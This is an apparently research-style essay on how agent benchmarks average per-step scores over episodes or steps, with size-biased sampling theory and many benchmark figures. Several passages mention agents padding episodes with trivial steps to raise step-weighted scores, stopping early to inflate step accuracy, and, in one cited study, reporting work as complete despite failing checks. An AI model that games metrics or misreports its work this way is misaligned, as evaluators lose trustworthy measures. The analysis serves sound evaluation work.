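The covariance identity also applies to traffic speeds. In the earlier example, half the passing vehicles travel at 30 mph and take 2 minutes per mile, and half travel at 60 mph and take 1 minute. The mean time is 1.5 minutes and the mean speed is 45 mph. Time multiplied by speed is 60 for both kinds of vehicle, so the covariance is 60 − 1.5 × 45 = −7.5. Dividing by the mean time of 1.5 gives −5 mph, which is the space-mean speed of 40 mph minus the time-mean speed of 45 mph.

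The two cases differ in what determines the sign of the covariance. A vehicle's speed determines how long it spends on each mile, so time always falls as speed rises and the covariance can't be positive. Wardrop made the same comparison in the other direction, starting from the vehicles in the photograph. Vehicles pass a fixed point at a rate proportional to their speed, so speed is both the weight and the score. The covariance is then the variance of speed, which can't be negative, and the identity becomes Wardrop's formula. Frank describes the same substitution in biology. When the trait is fitness itself, the change in mean fitness equals the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness.

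An agent's episode length doesn't determine its score. A short episode may be a quick success or an early crash, and a long one may be careful work or aimless repetition. The covariance between length and success can therefore have either sign, and it may differ between agents and between benchmarks. Time-mean speed is never lower than space-mean speed, but a step-weighted success rate can be higher or lower than the episode-weighted one.

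When every episode has the same number of correct steps, the step-weighted mean is the harmonic mean of the episodes' success rates, just as space-mean speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds recorded at a point. Correct steps correspond to distance and total steps to time, so the step success rate corresponds to speed. Suppose every episode needs 6 correct steps, any further steps are errors, and three episodes last 6, 8 and 12 steps. Their success rates are 100%, 75% and 50%, as in the original example, so the episode-weighted mean is again 75%, while the step-weighted mean is 18/26, or 69%. Under this condition, the step-weighted mean can never exceed the episode-weighted mean. The condition is strict, since tasks usually differ in how many correct steps they need and failed episodes often end before reaching that number.

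### Size-biased sampling

Agents do have an exact counterpart of Wardrop's formula, but it concerns episode length rather than success. Pick one step at random from all the steps in the data and ask how long its episode is. The average answer is the step-weighted mean of n, so putting x = n into the identity gives

mean length of the episode containing a random step = mean(n) + variance(n) / mean(n)

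In the three-episode example, the mean length is 6.67 steps and the variance is 27.6, so the step-weighted mean length is 6.67 + 27.6/6.67 = 10.8 steps. A reviewer who checked randomly chosen actions would see episodes that were, on average, 62% longer than the mean.

Statisticians call this *size-biased* or *length-biased* sampling. Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013), in *Size bias for one and all*, define the size-biased version of a quantity by multiplying the probability of each value by that value and dividing by the mean. They show that the size-biased average is mean(n²)/mean(n), which is another way to write the formula above. They also prove that size bias shifts the whole distribution upwards, so for any threshold, the share of steps in episodes longer than the threshold is at least as large as the share of episodes longer than it. In the example, the two-thirds of episodes with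 more than 3 steps contain 90% of the steps.

An earlier draft of that paper, *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010), illustrates the problem with a survey in a cafeteria. Of the students asked, 20% said they ate alone, 30% at a table of two, 30% at a table of three and 20% at a table of four. A hundred such students would fill 20 tables of one, 15 of two, 10 of three and 5 of four, so 40% of the occupied tables have one person, not 20%. The tables average 2 people each, but the table sizes the students report average 2.5.

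Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, traces the general idea to a 1934 paper by R. A. Fisher on how the method of finding cases affects estimates of their frequency. Rao extended it in the 1960s to any weight, not only size. One of his examples is a survey of family size among schoolchildren, which reaches large families more often than small ones and never reaches childless ones. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) lists others, including textile samples that pick up long fibres more often than short ones. Sampling an agent's steps has much the same problem as interviewing people in a shopping mall, where those who stay longest are the most likely to be interviewed.

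The weight can also favour small values. Rao describes a collection of skulls from ancient graves in Africa. Researchers could measure capacity only in the intact skulls, so he estimated the capacity of the broken ones from their other dimensions. In at least two collections, the broken skulls had a larger average capacity than the intact ones. Small skulls seem to have stayed intact more often, so averaging only the intact skulls would underestimate the average capacity of the original population.

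The *inspection paradox*, or waiting-time paradox, is size bias applied to intervals of time. If buses arrive at random, 10 minutes apart on average, a passenger who turns up at an arbitrary moment waits an average of 10 minutes rather than 5, because the passenger is more likely to arrive during a long interval than a short one. For random arrivals of this kind, the standard deviation of the intervals equals their mean, so the interval in which the passenger arrives lasts 10 + 100/10 = 20 minutes on average, and the average wait is half of that. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that are reliable on some tasks and not on similar ones. It represents a system's knowledge as points on a line and a user's task as a random position on it. Tasks fall into wide gaps between points more often than narrow ones, so the average gap users encounter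 is larger than the simple average over gaps.

Feld and Grofman (1977), in *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox, and Some Consequences*, measured the effect at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. The 737 classes taught there in spring 1974 had an average size of 40.5 students, with a standard deviation of 65.8. The average student was in a class of 147, which matches the formula (40.5 + 65.8²/40.5 = 147). The most extreme case was the music department, whose 30 classes averaged 55 students when each class counted once and 659 when each student counted once.

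Their attendance figures are an even closer match for agents, because attendance, like success, is a different quantity from size. Average attendance was 62% when every class counted once, but 52% of all registered students were attending, a weighting gap of −10 points. Class sizes varied so much (the coefficient of variation was 1.62) that a modest correlation of about −0.3 between size and attendance would produce this gap if attendance rates had a standard deviation of 20 points.

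Feld and Grofman predicted that making all classes about the same size would raise student attendance by 20%, from 52% to about 62%. They acknowledged that this assumes large classes cause poor attendance, which only an experiment could show. If students skip large classes because those courses are compulsory, splitting the classes up would bring the two averages together at 52% instead of 62%. Similarly, if an agent's long episodes score badly, a shorter step limit would reduce their weight in the step-weighted mean but would not necessarily make the agent complete more tasks.

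## How benchmarks average per-action scores

Offline benchmarks for web and phone agents report the share of actions that an agent gets right. Some papers average this share over episodes and others over steps, and several don't say which. Since recorded demonstrations fix the episode lengths, the gap between the two averages depends only on whether an agent is less accurate on long episodes than on short ones. On AndroidControl, a large phone benchmark, the gap is probably no more than two or three percentage points. Published scores change by more than that depending on which episodes a paper includes and what it counts as a step.

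The names of the scores are little help because they vary. Sager and colleagues, who surveyed 87 agents and 33 datasets, found that the step success rate is also called "partial match" and "action accuracy".

### Mind2Web and its successors

Mind2Web (Deng et al., 2023) contains 2,350 tasks that people demonstrated on 137 real websites. At each step, the model sees the task, the current page and the correct history of earlier actions, then chooses an element and an operation, such as clicking or typing. The step succeeds only if both are right. Deng et al. report a macro average across tasks, which is the episode-weighted mean.

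Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, use the same rule to test SeeAct, an agent that works from screenshots, but on slightly different episodes. They matched each page to a screenshot and kept a cleaned set of tasks, which reduced the "cross-task" test split (new tasks on familiar websites) from 252 tasks to 177. Flan-T5-XL, a language model fine-tuned on Mind2Web, scores 52.0% on the original split and 53.5% on the cleaned one. On unfamiliar websites, it scores 38.9% and 41.1%, respectively.

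A later paper on the same benchmark, *Ponder & Press* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), seems to use the step-weighted mean instead. Its appendix describes Mind2Web's step success rate as "measured among all steps", though this may only be a loose description of what the score covers. If the phrase is exact, the paper's results table compares step-weighted scores with any episode-weighted scores it took from earlier work, all under the heading "Step SR".

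A benchmark's code may calculate scores differently from its published formula. *Ponder & Press* reports this in OmniACT, a benchmark of desktop and web tasks. OmniACT's formula for its "action score" covers only attempts in which the agent predicted the right sequence of actions, so the score and its penalties add up to 100%. The evaluation script also applies penalties to the other attempts, and the action score and penalties add up to the sequence score instead. One agent had a sequence score of 30.9% and an action score of 84.8% under the formula, but the script could not have given it an action score above 30.9%.

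Papers also have to decide how to combine test splits. *Ponder & Press* reports step success rates of 41.0%, 36.2% and 40.4% on Mind2Web's three splits and gives their simple average, 39.2%. One split contains more than two-thirds of the test tasks in the cleaned dataset. Weighting the splits by their number of tasks, using Zheng and colleagues' counts, raises the average to 39.9%, and weighting them by their number of steps gives the same result.

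### Android in the Wild

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents 715,142 demonstrations of phone tasks. It counts a tap as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen's size from the recorded tap, or if both taps fall within the same enlarged element. An episode's "partial match" score is its number of correct actions divided by its length. The paper reports the average of these scores, which appears to be an episode-weighted mean, although it doesn't specify how it combines episodes.

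Android in the Wild divides its data into five subsets, covering Google apps, app installation, web shopping, general tasks and short single-step tasks. Rawles and colleagues score each subset separately and average the five scores equally, because the subsets differ so much in size. The Google apps subset has 625,542 episodes, while the general subset has 9,476. Since each subset contributes the same share of its episodes to the standard test, one general episode counts about 66 times as much as one Google apps episode. If an agent scores 80% on Google apps and 70% on each of the other subsets, the equal average is 72%, whereas pooling all the episodes would give about 79%.

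The same table may contain more than one kind of average. Rawles and colleagues tested their own trained agents on the full test sets, but tested prompted language models on a random sample of 288 episodes for each type of test. All ten language model scores match whole numbers out of 288. For example, 30.9% is 89/288 and 44.4% is 128/288. Averages of fractional episode scores would be very unlikely to match whole numbers all ten times. The confidence intervals are also the kind used for yes-or-no outcomes.

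Most likely, each of the 288 items was a single action, marked right or wrong. If the researchers took one random action from each sampled episode, the result still estimates an episode-weighted mean. If they drew 288 actions from all the steps in the test set, it estimates a step-weighted mean.

### AndroidControl

*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, a dataset of 15,283 demonstrations from 833 apps. The full test set contains 1,543 episodes. Li and colleagues report "step-wise accuracy", which measures the success of each step, but they give no formula for averaging it.

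To save money, they tested some models on 500 steps drawn at random from the full test set and treated the results as an approximation of the full score. This suggests that the full score is a step-weighted mean, because that is what a random sample of steps estimates. One model scored 35.2% on the sample and 35.0% on the full set, and a fine-tuned model scored 62.6% and 64.8%. With 500 steps, sampling error is about two points, so this agreement can't rule out an episode-weighted average on the full set.

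The evidence is much stronger for a recent paper that uses the benchmark, *GUI-JEPA* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026). It presents a small, fast model that scores every available action on a phone screen instead of writing out its choice as text. The validation set has 137 episodes and 690 steps. The paper lists 18 validation scores for individual training runs, and each is a whole number of steps out of 690. For instance, 62.46% is 431/690. Averaging 137 separate episode scores would almost never produce this pattern, so the paper must be pooling steps.

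Other papers on phone and computer agents also pool steps across episodes. *BacktrackAgent* (2025) gives the worked example (3 + 1 + 3)/(3 + 3 + 4), which is 70%. Averaging the three episodes' rates would give 69.4%, so the choice hardly matters in this example. *Mobile-Bench-v2* (2025) also defines its step score as a ratio of counts.

| Paper | Average over episodes or steps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
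| Deng and colleagues | Episodes | Stated |
| Zheng and colleagues | Episodes | Stated |
| *Ponder & Press* | Probably steps | Wording of the appendix |
| Rawles and colleagues | Probably episodes, then five subsets equally | Definition of the episode score |
| Li and colleagues | Probably steps | Use of randomly sampled steps |
| *GUI-JEPA* | Steps | Scores match whole step counts |
| *BacktrackAgent* | Steps | Worked formula |
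| *Mobile-Bench-v2* | Steps | Ratio of counts |

In a survey of papers up to 2024, Sager and colleagues wrote that macro averaging "seems to be the prevailing approach" and traced it to Mind2Web. That fits the web benchmarks that followed Mind2Web's rule, but pooling is at least as common among the phone benchmarks and later papers covered here.

### What counts as a step or a test episode

The number of steps in a demonstrated episode depends on how researchers process the recorded actions. *GUI-JEPA* counts 8,444 steps in AndroidControl's 1,543 test episodes, while Li and colleagues had 7,897 in the same episodes after processing. They merged each tap on a text field with the typing that followed it, and dropped taps that they couldn't link to an element on the screen. They also added a final "terminate" action to every episode, which the agent uses to declare the task finished or impossible.

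The added terminate actions make up 1,543 of the 7,897 steps, or about a fifth. A fine-tuned model given only the overall goal predicted the right action type for 38.6% of them, compared with 88.1% of clicks. Leaving them out would raise an overall accuracy of 65% to about 71%. *GUI-JEPA* has no terminate action, so its accuracy and that of Li and colleagues aren't directly comparable even if both papers pool their steps.

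The terminate action also gets more weight in an episode-weighted mean than in a step-weighted one when episodes differ in length. If one episode has two actions and another has ten, and both end with terminate, that action gets 30% of the weight in the episode-weighted mean and 17% in the step-weighted mean. A hard final action therefore lowers the episode-weighted mean more.

Averaging scores from overlapping test subsets also gives some episodes more weight than others. AndroidControl has separate subsets for unfamiliar apps, tasks and app categories, and Li and colleagues average the three in one of their analyses. According to the counts in *GUI-JEPA*, 606 episodes belong to all three subsets, while 102 belong only to the unfamiliar-task subset. If the three subset scores count equally and each subset weights its episodes equally, an episode in all three subsets gets about 3.4 times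 the weight of one that is only in the unfamiliar-task subset.

The averaging method changes the scores in *GUI-JEPA*. Given only the overall goal, the agent had a mean accuracy of 46.7% over three training runs when each step from the unfamiliar episodes was counted once. The simple average of the three subset scores is 45.5%.

The largest differences come from the choice of test set. The main version of the *GUI-JEPA* agent gets 61.0% of steps right on tasks similar to its training data and 53.8% on the full test set. The paper also collected ten scores for other agents from the literature, six of which were reported without saying which test subset they covered. A reader comparing such scores could be off by seven points even if the steps were all averaged the same way.

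### How large the weighting gap is

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the gap between episode-weighted and step-weighted averages. They plotted accuracy against task length for AndroidControl tasks of 1 to 20 steps and found it roughly flat. They argue that a step's difficulty doesn't depend on the task's length. If so, length and step success have almost no covariance, and the two averages are nearly equal.

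If step accuracy is "roughly flat" across task lengths, the covariance identity limits the gap between the episode-weighted and step-weighted averages. Only the average accuracy at each length affects the gap, since differences among episodes of the same length don't contribute to the covariance. Li and colleagues give step accuracies of 64–71% for tasks of 5 and 6 steps. If the average at every other length also lies in that seven-point range, the standard deviation of these averages can't exceed 3.5 points. Task lengths average 5.5 steps, and 90% of them lie between 1 and 13, which suggests a coefficient of variation of about 0.65. Under that assumption about accuracy, the gap can't exceed the product of these two numbers, about 2.3 points in either direction.

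Long episodes may be harder in other datasets. Rawles and colleagues noticed that their agent usually got the early steps right and made more mistakes later. An agent that gets 80% of the first four actions right in any episode and 60% of the rest would score 80% on a 4-step episode and 67% on a 12-step one. Across these two episodes, the episode-weighted mean would be 73% and the step-weighted mean would be 70%.

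The gap for Mind2Web can only be estimated roughly, using assumed values. If episode lengths had a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and step success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the gap could not exceed 12.5 points. A correlation of −0.2 between length and success would produce a gap of −2.5 points, enough to obscure small improvements over earlier agents if one paper averaged over episodes and the next over steps.

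The choice between episode and step averages matters less when comparing agents within a single study. Suppose two agents score 60% and 55% when averaged over episodes, and both score two points lower when averaged over steps. The five-point lead stays the same. The ranking can reverse only if the difference between the two averages varies between the agents by more than the lead, which requires one agent to be relatively better at long tasks. In online evaluation, the ranking can reverse even without this difference in ability, because each agent's behaviour determines its own episode lengths.

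### Step success and task success

The gap between the two averages is much smaller than the gap between step success and task success. In the Mind2Web results given earlier, Flan-T5-XL got 52.0% of steps right on the cross-task split but completed only 5.2% of tasks. Current agents are far stronger, but the arithmetic behind these scores still applies.

A common shortcut estimates the task success rate by raising the step success rate to the power of the number of steps. Li and colleagues use it to estimate that an agent needs 99% accuracy per step to complete 95% of five-step tasks, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. The shortcut treats steps as independent, which they describe as a simplifying assumption. For Mind2Web, where tasks average 7.3 actions, the model's step success rate of 52% gives an estimate of 0.52^7.3, or 0.8%, which is about 2 of the 252 test tasks. The model completed 13.

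Differences in task length explain part of the error. At 52% accuracy per step, a 3-step task has a 14% chance of success and a 12-step task has almost none. A test with equal numbers of each would have a task success rate of 7%, but applying the formula to the average length of 7.5 steps gives only 0.7%. This estimate is too low because the short tasks, which supply nearly all the successes, are treated as if they were 7.5 steps long.

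Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right on half of a set of 7-step tasks and 14% on the other half. It completes about 48% of the easier tasks and hardly any of the harder ones, so its overall success rate is about 24%. Raising its average step accuracy, 52%, to the seventh power would give only 1%. Differences in length and difficulty may both help explain how GPT-3.5 completed 0.8% of Mind2Web tasks, or 2 of 252, while getting only 17.4% of steps right. Raising 17.4% to the power of the number of steps predicts one success in about 350,000 attempts for a task of average length, but one in about 190 for a 3-step task.

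Multiplying step accuracy across steps also fails to predict task success on AndroidControl, where Li and colleagues report success by task length. Their fine-tuned model completed 21.3% of 5-step tasks and 7.6% of 6-step tasks. Its step accuracy was between 64% and 71%, which would give 11–18% for 5-step tasks and 7–13% for 6-step tasks. One extra step at that accuracy should have reduced 21.3% to about 14 or 15%, so the 6-step tasks probably differed in some other way, or there were too few tasks of each length for a precise estimate.

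A better step success rate doesn't guarantee a better task success rate. On Mind2Web's cross-task split, the smaller Flan-T5-L got fewer steps right than Flan-T5-XL (50.3% against 52.0%) but completed more tasks (7.1% against 5.2%). The difference in completed tasks is five out of 252 and could easily be chance. Even so, a lead of less than two points in step success is poor evidence of which model would complete more tasks.

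Agents can differ much more on live websites than in their offline step scores. Zheng and colleagues tested SeeAct's planning, rather than a fully automatic agent, by having people translate the model's written plans into clicks. Offline, this version got 61.9% of cross-task steps right, 8.4 points more than the best alternative. Online, it completed 51.1% of tasks, compared with 8.9% for Flan-T5. They attribute the discrepancy between offline and online results to the fact that a task can be done in many valid ways, while a recorded demonstration contains only one.

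### Current practice

Sager and colleagues recommend task success as the main result, because one wrong action in a long task can have serious consequences while barely affecting the step success rate. For offline datasets, they suggest reporting the step success rate as a reproducible substitute, along with task success on live websites where possible. They also found no standard evaluation method in the field. On MiniWoB++, a set of simple web tasks, studies used 104, 64 and 55 tasks and then compared their averages directly.

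Most agent benchmarks in 2026 report episode success as their main result, but step scores remain useful for quick comparisons that don't require a live device. *GUI-JEPA*, for example, uses them to measure how much accuracy its small model loses in exchange for speed, and leaves whole-task completion to future work. Some papers are now more explicit about the weights. *HybridCUA* (September 2026), on computer-use agents, warns that shares pooled over all steps give long episodes more weight.

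## When the agent's own behaviour sets the episode length

In online evaluation, an episode's length is a result of the test, as its success is. An agent may finish quickly, repeat an action that doesn't work, give up, declare a task finished when it isn't, or continue until it hits a step limit. The same task can therefore have different weights in two agents' step-weighted means.

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same two tasks, and each gets 80% of its steps right on the first task and 40% on the second. Agent A takes 10 steps on each task, so its step-weighted mean is 60%. Agent B takes 10 steps on the first and 40 on the second, so its step-weighted mean is 24/50, or 48%. B is as accurate as A on each task, but its mean is lower because the second task supplies 80% of its steps and only half of A's.

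Real agents can differ this much. *Mind2Act World* (2026) tested three current models as robot controllers in 900 episodes each. Each episode had a limit of 150 decisions and a separate limit on simulated time.

| | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Gemini-4-Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean decisions per episode | 79.6 | 111.8 | about 33 |
| Agent chose to stop | 51% | 43% | 92% |
| Reached the decision limit | 3% | 32% | 0% |
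| Reached the time limit | 8% | 10% | 1% |
| Environment recorded completion | 37% | 15% | 7% |

If a researcher drew decisions at random from all 2,700 episodes, about half would come from DeepSeek and 15% from Gemini.

### How much longer failed runs are

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* compared three coding agents on two sets of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Its length figures compare means, so the gaps of about 3 to 15 points calculated earlier apply at success rates near 50%. The study doesn't report step-weighted success rates.

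It does give the number of successful and failed runs for each agent, which allows a calculation at the actual success rates.

| Agent and task set | Mean steps, successes | Mean steps, failures | Episode success rate | Step-weighted rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158 | 178 | 57% | 54% |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152 | 180 | 67% | 63% |
| OpenHands, Lite | 61 | 80 | 42% | 35% |
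| OpenHands, Verified | 54 | 99 | 54% | 39% |
| Prometheus, Lite | 87 | 136 | 27% | 19% |
| Prometheus, Verified | 147 | 221 | 55% | 45% |

The counts leave out some runs, mostly Prometheus's, so its success rates are approximate. The study also counts an agent's reasoning, its action and the result as three separate steps. That inflates the lengths but has little effect on the ratios if successful and failed runs contain a similar mix of the three.

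*Beyond Resolution Rates* found that, for all 19 coding agents it examined on SWE-bench Verified, failed runs were longer than the same agent's successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. With these differences and each agent's own success rate, the earlier formula for pass-or-fail outcomes gives step-weighted success rates 2 to 16 percentage points below the episode-weighted ones.

The opposite result in that paper comes from comparing different agents on the same task, since each agent attempted each task once. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. This may mean only that the better agents are more thorough. All 19 agents took more steps on harder tasks, which explains at least part of why each agent's failures are longer. The cause doesn't change the weighting gap for a single agent.

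Computer-use agents, which operate a desktop or browser as a person would, have larger length ratios. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Failed runs were about 2.8 times as long as successful ones for EvoCUA-8B, which solved 43.3% of tasks, and about 2.5 times as long for Qwen3-VL-8B, which solved 30.8%. If the length ratios and success rates come from the same runs, the step-weighted success rates would be about 21% and 15%, about half the episode-weighted rates.

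Wei and colleagues attribute the long failures partly to agents getting stuck, because failed runs contained far more repeated actions. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in tests of six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. Repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows lengthened the failed runs. For three of the agents, failed runs had nearly twice as many steps as successful ones. One of the three, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61.3% of the tasks. If its failed runs averaged exactly twice as many steps as its successful ones, its step-weighted success rate would be 44%.

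The length ratio also differs between models in *ReCast* (2026), which compiled 2,540 agent runs for research on tracing outcomes to individual steps. Failed runs averaged 25.9 steps and successful ones 17.2, a ratio of 1.5. Among the three main models, the ratio was 1.3 for Qwen3-235B, 1.4 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 1.7 for GPT-4o.

### Agents that stop too soon

Many failures end well before any limit. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has coding agents build on their own earlier code in a series of stages, each with a time budget. Of the failed stages, only 12% ran to within five minutes of the budget, and in 52% the agent reported the work as complete without mentioning a failing check or missing requirement. Successful stages may finish even sooner, so these figures don't show that failures are shorter than successes.

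How an agent fails depends on its model and on how it interacts with the computer. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), agents that read web pages as text usually stopped with the task unfinished, whereas agents that used only the graphical interface often never declared the task finished. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which sets tasks in scientific software, found that a Qwen model's unsuccessful episodes averaged 48.5 minutes and that it ran out of time on 37.3% of attempts. A Haiku model's unsuccessful episodes averaged 7.7 minutes, and it never ran out of time.

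An average length can hide these differences. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) gave agents chemistry questions to answer using a simulator, with a limit of 24 steps. The median run took 7 or 8 steps across the agents that completed the test. But the agents based on Claude Opus and Sonnet reached the limit in more than 60% of their failures. The GPT-based agents reached it in fewer than 10% of theirs, and their median failure took 7 to 9 steps.

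Shorter runs can accompany either better or worse performance. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) added command-line access to a model that had worked only through the graphical interface. Its average run on OSWorld fell from 31.6 steps to 22.1, and its success rate fell from 38.8% to 18.4%. Chen and colleagues interpret the shorter runs as early failures, although a single command can also replace several clicks. When they instead trained the original model to use the graphical interface better, its runs also averaged 22.1 steps, but its success rate rose to 50.4%.

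*MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for materials science software, deals with this problem by reporting the mean number of steps both for all episodes and for successful ones only. On its tasks with a graphical interface, 40–70% of the episodes that agents ended themselves were failures. Failures that end early lower the first mean and make an agent look efficient, but they are excluded from the second. Graphical tasks in the benchmark typically take 35–42 steps and coding tasks 1–4, because each coding step runs a complete script. A step-weighted mean over both types would therefore mostly describe the graphical tasks.

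### Step accuracy in live runs

Sager and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that step-level scores exist only for offline datasets, because the rewards in live environments don't show which individual actions were correct. Researchers have since paid people to label individual steps. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), annotators judged runs on 305 computer tasks and found that 59.8% of steps made progress on some part of the task. The runs averaged 55.1 steps, with a standard deviation of 33.4.

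The annotators also divided each task into subgoals. The agents took 6.2 steps on average on subgoals they completed and 18.7 on those where they made progress but didn't finish. Completed subgoals made up 85% of those attempted but, calculating from these averages, only about two-thirds of the steps.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides step labels and run lengths separately for successes and failures. Five models each attempted 200 tasks from four existing benchmarks, giving 1,000 runs with 8,509 labelled steps. Two experts labelled each step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if neutral or exploratory, and −1 if wrong or harmful. They also gave −1 to every later step that depended on an error, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something independent of it.

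The figures below come from those labels. The two averages for correct steps assume that accuracy doesn't vary with length among runs with the same outcome.

| Benchmark | Mean steps, failures | Mean steps, successes | Episode success rate | Share of steps in successes | Correct steps, episode-weighted | Correct steps, step-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.2 | 2.7 | 64% | 48% | 62% | 53% |
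| GAIA | 7.8 | 4.0 | 33% | 20% | 45% | 38% |
| BFCL | 9.6 | 11.5 | 41% | 45% | 76% | 77% |
| τ²-Bench | 15.8 | 12.6 | 50% | 45% | 68% | 66% |

HotpotQA and GAIA require agents to find information, BFCL requires a series of software calls, and τ²-Bench simulates conversations with customers. Failed runs were longer than successful ones on all except BFCL. Fan and colleagues attribute the exception to BFCL's rules, which end a round of interaction as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool. A model that answers too soon therefore cannot continue, and its failed run is short. On the other benchmarks, failing models tend to keep exploring.

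On BFCL, weighting by steps instead of episodes raises the share of correct steps by only about one point. Failed and successful runs were similar in length, so the weight of successful runs rises only from 41% to 45%. In successful runs 92% of steps were correct, compared with 64% in failed runs. On HotpotQA, the shares were 82% in successful runs and 26% in failed runs. Failed runs there were nearly twice as long as successful ones, so weighting by steps lowers the share of correct steps by 9 points.

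The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before making more errors. The labelling rule strengthens this effect because it counts every step after an unrecovered mistake as wrong. If two agents make their first mistake on step 4 and never recover, one that stops there has 3 of 4 steps right (75%), while one that continues to step 12 has 3 of 12 right (25%). Averaging over episodes wouldn't remove the advantage of stopping early, because the two episodes' scores already differ.

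AgentProcessBench's two official metrics measure something else. They test how well language models can act as judges of other agents' steps:

StepAcc = step labels that match the human label / all steps

FirstErrAcc = runs in which the judge finds the same first error as the humans / all runs

StepAcc is a step-weighted mean, while FirstErrAcc counts every run once. A run counts as correct in FirstErrAcc if neither the judge nor the humans mark an error. The best judge, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, scored 81.6% on StepAcc and 65.8% on FirstErrAcc. Fan and colleagues present FirstErrAcc as a fairer measure because early stopping can inflate the share of correct steps, but FirstErrAcc compares judges and doesn't correct the small model's own step score.

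Every judge labels the same runs, so the weights are the same for every judge, but they still affect the results. The overall StepAcc scores match an average over all steps, in which τ²-Bench has about 41% of the weight and HotpotQA 10%. On this average, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking leads GPT-5.2-Thinking by 72.8% to 71.0%. If the four benchmarks counted equally, both would score 70.8%.

### How a ranking can reverse

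Suppose agents A and B each attempt 100 tasks, and every successful run takes 10 steps. A solves 50 tasks, and its failures also take 10 steps. B solves 55, but its failures take 20 steps.

| | Episode success rate | Length ratio | Steps in successes | All steps | Step-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Agent B | 55% | 2 | 550 | 1,450 | 38% |

B's success rate is 5 points higher than A's when weighted by episode, but 12 points lower when weighted by step. B is the better choice for getting as many tasks done as possible, but A needs fewer steps per completed task (20, against 26 for B). When successful runs are the same length for both agents, the step-weighted rate ranks them by completed tasks per step, so it partly measures efficiency.

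Step weighting divides an agent's odds of success by its length ratio. B's odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and A's are 1, so B keeps its lead as long as its failures are less than 1.22 times as long as its successes. In general, the agent with the higher success rate loses its lead if its length ratio exceeds the other agent's by a larger factor than its odds do.

Step weighting changes the order of some of the 19 coding agents in *Beyond Resolution Rates*. Trae with the Doubao model solved 78.5% of tasks, and EPAM-AI with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 76.8%. Trae's failures were 65.1% longer than its successes, while EPAM-AI's were 19.9% longer. The step-weighted rates calculated from these figures are 69% for Trae and 73% for EPAM-AI, and Trae falls from second place to seventh. Lower in the table, SWE-agent with a 32-billion-parameter model solved 40.2% of tasks and Skywork solved 38.1%. SWE-agent's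 failures were more than twice as long as its successes, and its step-weighted rate is 24%, compared with 34% for Skywork.

An agent can also raise its score by padding an episode with easy actions. Suppose it gets 4 of 8 steps right, then adds 8 trivial steps that a grader marks as correct. Its score for that episode rises from 50% to 75%, which raises both the episode-weighted and step-weighted averages. B's fall from 55% to 38% is different because only the weights change, not the episode scores.

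If the grader scores only whole tasks, padding can't raise the episode success rate, but it can raise the step-weighted one. If B took 10 unnecessary steps in each successful run, all its runs would last 20 steps and its step-weighted rate would rise from 38% to 55%, although it would complete no more tasks.

Agents differ in how many actions they combine into one step. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install and run research software, Grok-4.20 issued only 10.4 commands per task, but these contained 115.3 smaller commands chained together. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per call to the model, while Claude Opus 4.6 always took exactly one. If an agent combines actions equally in all its runs, every episode shrinks by the same factor and its step-weighted mean stays the same. The mean changes only if the agent combines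 more actions in some episodes than in others, for instance by chaining commands when work goes well and trying them one at a time when it doesn't.

### Step limits

A step limit caps the length of failures, so it also limits the gap between the episode-weighted and step-weighted success rates. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks in 10 steps each and fails the other half by running until it reaches the limit. Its step-weighted success rate is 9% with a limit of 100 steps, 17% with a limit of 50, and 33% with a limit of 20. Its episode-weighted success rate is 50% in all three cases. For an agent like this, the step-weighted rate depends heavily on the limit the benchmark's designers chose.

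The same limit affects agents differently. Lowering the limit in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* from 24 steps to 12 would halve the length of more than 60% of the Opus and Sonnet agents' failed episodes, but fewer than 10% of the GPT agents'. In *Mind2Act World*, lowering the limit from 150 decisions to 100 would remove at least 50 decisions from nearly a third of DeepSeek's episodes. It would probably change little for Gemini, which averaged 33 decisions per episode.

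A lower limit can also turn successes into failures. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), most of a robot agent's unsuccessful episodes reached the limit on simulated steps. This happened in 229 episodes when the agent directed the robot itself. Giving it access to a separately trained control model, π₀.₅, turned 72 of these failures into successes, mostly on tasks with many stages, so some of the 229 may have come from working too slowly. On tasks that required high precision, only 2 of 59 failures became successes, so extra time alone would probably not have helped much there.

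### Common weights

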